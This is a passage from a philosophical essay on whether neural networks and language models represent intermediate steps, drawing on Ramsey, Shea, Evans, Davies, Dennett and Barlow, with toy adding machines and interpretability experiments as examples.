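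Chalmers thinks this work can go ahead before people agree on whether AI systems have minds. He suggests a broader category of generalised attitudes, which would include even a thermostat's representation that the room is at 60 degrees and its goal of 70. A model could have a generalised attitude towards "the animal is a spider" without believing anything in the way a person does.

### More than a relay

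The firing pin example comes from the philosopher William Ramsey. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he poses what he calls the job description challenge, which is to explain how a physical state serves as a representation in a system. A theory of what determines a state's content does not meet this challenge, because it may assume that the state is a representation. Ward (2026) also treats these as separate questions.

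Ramsey thinks that many theories about brains and neural networks fail the challenge. In these theories, a state counts as a representation because it responds reliably to some stimulus and then influences other states. But a relay in an electrical circuit does that too. Ramsey argues that these theories would explain just as much without the talk of representation. If he is right, the first two premises of the simple argument describe only what a relay does, and better experiments of the same kind would not show that the state is a representation.

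*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes one popular response, which is to require that a representation can function without depending on one specific stimulus. Ward adds that states that direct action must similarly be separable from particular behaviours. The firing pin meets neither requirement, because it has one normal cause and one effect.

Shea's answer depends on what representations help to explain. In the rifle, the finger moves the trigger, the trigger releases the pin, the pin ignites the charge, and the bullet leaves. Explaining the shot by what the pin represents would only rename these steps. Shea contrasts this with a monkey that has learned to choose the larger of two collections of objects. Some of its brain activity varies with the number of objects, whether it sees or hears them and however they are arranged. The monkey can reach for the larger collection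 with many different movements.

A description of only the signals entering the monkey's eyes and ears and the muscles it moved would list many chains of events that seem unrelated. Saying that the activity represents the number of objects shows what these chains have in common. Shea calls this bridging, because the internal state connects many different inputs with a fact about the world. He also requires that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised the behaviour, which gives a standard for success. The accuracy of the representation can then help explain why the monkey succeeds or fails.

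A language model's "spider" state is a much better candidate for a representation than the firing pin. Many descriptions can lead to it, it can contribute to answers about legs, food or silk, and training has favoured connections that improved the model's predictions. It is harder to say whether the state is about spiders or only about the word, because many models process only text. Harding avoids this problem by defining representation relative to a task the researcher chooses. Yetman accepts this for practical work but thinks a general theory should not depend on that choice.

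Ramsey's position also leaves more room for intermediate steps than his criticism of neural networks might suggest. He accepts that a system represents things if it carries out a large computation through smaller ones, because the smaller computations need inputs and outputs that stand for something. For example, to explain how the stepwise adding machine adds three numbers by adding two numbers twice, we have to treat the state that passes between its parts as a number. So on his view, a neural network represents its intermediate steps if it divides up its task this way, and well-controlled interchange interventions provide evidence about whether it does.

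Some philosophers would still resist the conclusion that the step is represented. Shea discusses Frances Egan's view that content is a gloss that helps theorists understand how a system performs a task. An experimenter can accept this view and still use the test, because overwriting the register changes the display whether the 7 is a real property of the register or a helpful description of it. The table machine has no corresponding state to overwrite.

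### Deriving meanings or listing them

Philosophers of language faced a similar problem before Dennett proposed his test. In 1981, Gareth Evans considered a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "Ann runs". One speaker might know what each name and predicate means and use this to derive the meanings of the sentences. Another might have learned all 100 sentences separately. Both would understand the same sentences in the same way, so it is not obvious what it means to say that only one of them derives the meanings.

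Evans suggested looking at how speakers gain and lose the ability. Someone who derives meanings and has learned "Ann" and "runs" from other sentences can understand "Ann runs" without having heard it before. And if an injury destroys that person's knowledge of the name "Ann", all ten sentences about Ann become unintelligible together. If the other speaker lost ten of the 100 sentences at random, the chance that all ten would share a name or a predicate is

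20 / C(100, 10) ≈ 1 in 870 billion,

where C(100, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten sentences from 100.

However, the losses might not be random. If the second speaker's brain stored all the sentences about Ann next to each other, one small injury could remove them even if the speaker never had a separate entry for the name. Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a stricter requirement. Whenever the derivations of several sentences use the same piece of information, the speaker's understanding of those sentences must have a common cause, not just separate causes that are close together.

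Davies also looked at how speakers revise what they know. If Ann changes her name to Beth, someone with a single entry for the name can correct that entry and understand all ten sentences containing it in the new way. Revision can even distinguish between theories of a speaker's knowledge that differ very little. A speaker might have 20 entries for words plus one general rule for combining them, or 20 entries with a combining rule built into each predicate. The first speaker could change how all 100 sentences are understood by changing the general rule, whereas the second would have to change ten predicates.

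This resembles Dennett's test, because it compares two systems that reach the same conclusions and looks for an effect that only one of them would show. But Davies asks for a whole pattern of effects with a common cause, while Dennett asked only for some effect that depends on the step. In the stepwise adding machine, eight pairs of digits add up to 7 and the third dial has ten positions, so 80 settings put a 7 in the register. If the register turned every 7 into a 9, exactly those 80 settings would show a total that was too high by two. To get the same pattern in the table machine, somebody would have to misprint 80 separate rows.

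Some experiments on language models come close to this. Replacing "France" with "China" inside Claude changed the answers to four questions, as we would expect if one state contributed to all of them. With long training, Zhang and colleagues' network also got better at using the same middle entity regardless of which fact it came from.

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his requirement. Their states overlap and vary with context, so two inputs that share an element may share a cause only approximately. Budding (2025) disagrees, arguing that some architectural features of large language models satisfy Davies's conditions. The experiments suggest an answer between these two views. Many of Anthropic's other swaps failed, so there may be a common cause for some concepts and questions but not others. It seems more useful to measure how much of the pattern a single state explains than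 to ask whether the whole network meets the requirement.

### Steps built into the mechanism

The common cause Davies requires doesn't have to be a stored sentence. A mechanism that deals with every sentence about Ann would meet his requirement even if nothing in it spelled out whom the name refers to. This is weaker than what Robert Matthews calls the "Received View" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*), on which people who know a language have an explicit internal representation of its rules.

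In *Styles of Mental Representation*, an essay from the early 1980s, Dennett distinguished three ways for a system to have information. Information is explicit if the system contains a physical structure that stands for it, in a place where it matters, and has some means of reading that structure. It is implicit if it follows logically from something explicit. Tacit information is know-how built into the way the system works. Dennett thought explicit representations depend on this know-how, because a system that had to look up a rule for applying each of its rules would never get started.

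All three occur in the adding machines when the dials are at 3, 4 and 5:

| Information | Stepwise machine | Table machine |
|---|---|---|
| The first sum is 7 | Explicit, in the register | Implicit in the settings of the dials |
| How to add two numbers | Tacit, in the working of its parts | Absent, since its maker did the adding |

Dennett's test is for explicit steps, such as the 7 in the register. The machine has no such state for the rule of addition. Changing the rule would mean rebuilding the machine, just as changing what a network can do usually means changing its weights.

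The difference between implicit and explicit information also helps explain why a system would use intermediate steps. A step can make the information a system has received easier to use, even though it adds no new information. Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina already carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could read the object's identity. Similarly, "the animal that spins webs" implies "spider", but a model may need to make "spider" explicit before it can look up the number of legs.

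A built-in regularity is easy to mistake for a step. Another of Dennett's examples is a chess program whose designer remarks that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark may predict the program's moves very well, but the program contains no such statement, and the tendency results from its other rules. A soap bubble is an even plainer case. It takes the shape with the smallest surface, which a mathematician could find with calculus, but *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* points out that we would only be joking if we said the bubble knows calculus.

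Vision probably relies on built-in premises too. People tend to see a shaded circle as a bump if it is lighter at the top and as a dent if it is lighter at the bottom, which makes sense if light usually comes from above. The brain could represent that premise each time, or its circuits could just turn one pattern of shading into "bump" and the other into "dent". Pessoa and colleagues suggest that one version of the debate about filling in is only about inference, namely how many of the premises the brain has to supply and how often it can reach the conclusion without them.

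If a premise is built into a system, a search for a temporary state that represents it will find nothing, even though the conclusion depends on the premise in a sense. The negative result would correctly indicate that the step is not represented, but it would be misleading about the system's know-how. Ramsey would avoid this confusion by no longer calling such know-how representation, since he thinks it is just a disposition of the mechanism. Dennett's three terms allow the same distinction while keeping the word "representation".

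### Barlow's objection

In a 1998 commentary on Pessoa and colleagues, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow questioned whether jumping to a conclusion and filling in are alternatives. Pessoa and colleagues had argued that activity spreading across the visual cortex counts against Dennett's view that the brain jumps to conclusions. Barlow replied that the brain needs some neural mechanism to jump to a conclusion. It has to estimate what is likely from incomplete evidence, and the spreading activity might be how it does that. On this view, inference, jumping to a conclusion and spreading activity are "different levels of description of the same process".

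Barlow is right that inference and spreading activity are compatible. Finding one is no evidence against the other, just as finding gears in an adding machine is no evidence that it does not add. Dennett does not claim that the brain reaches its conclusions without any physical process in between.

But jumping and stepping are different procedures at the same level of description. The table machine and the stepwise machine both compute a sum with moving parts, but they get from the dials to the display in different ways. Shea makes the point about the monkey that chooses the larger collection. More than one algorithm could produce its choices, but "there is a fact of the matter about which algorithm is at work".

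Experiments can therefore test whether the brain spreads brightness across a surface or attaches a single label to it. Paradiso and Nakayama's masks gave evidence that it spreads brightness across a white disc. The brain may still have made an inference about the disc, but the result shows that any such inference passed through intermediate places.

Barlow's objection has some force against loose talk of steps. Every physical process goes through intermediate states, so a jump at one level of detail will look gradual at a finer one. While the table machine turns to the correct row, its pointer passes over many other rows, but none of those positions stands for 3 + 4. To claim that a system took a step, one has to specify the step and find a state that stands for it and affects the result in the right way.
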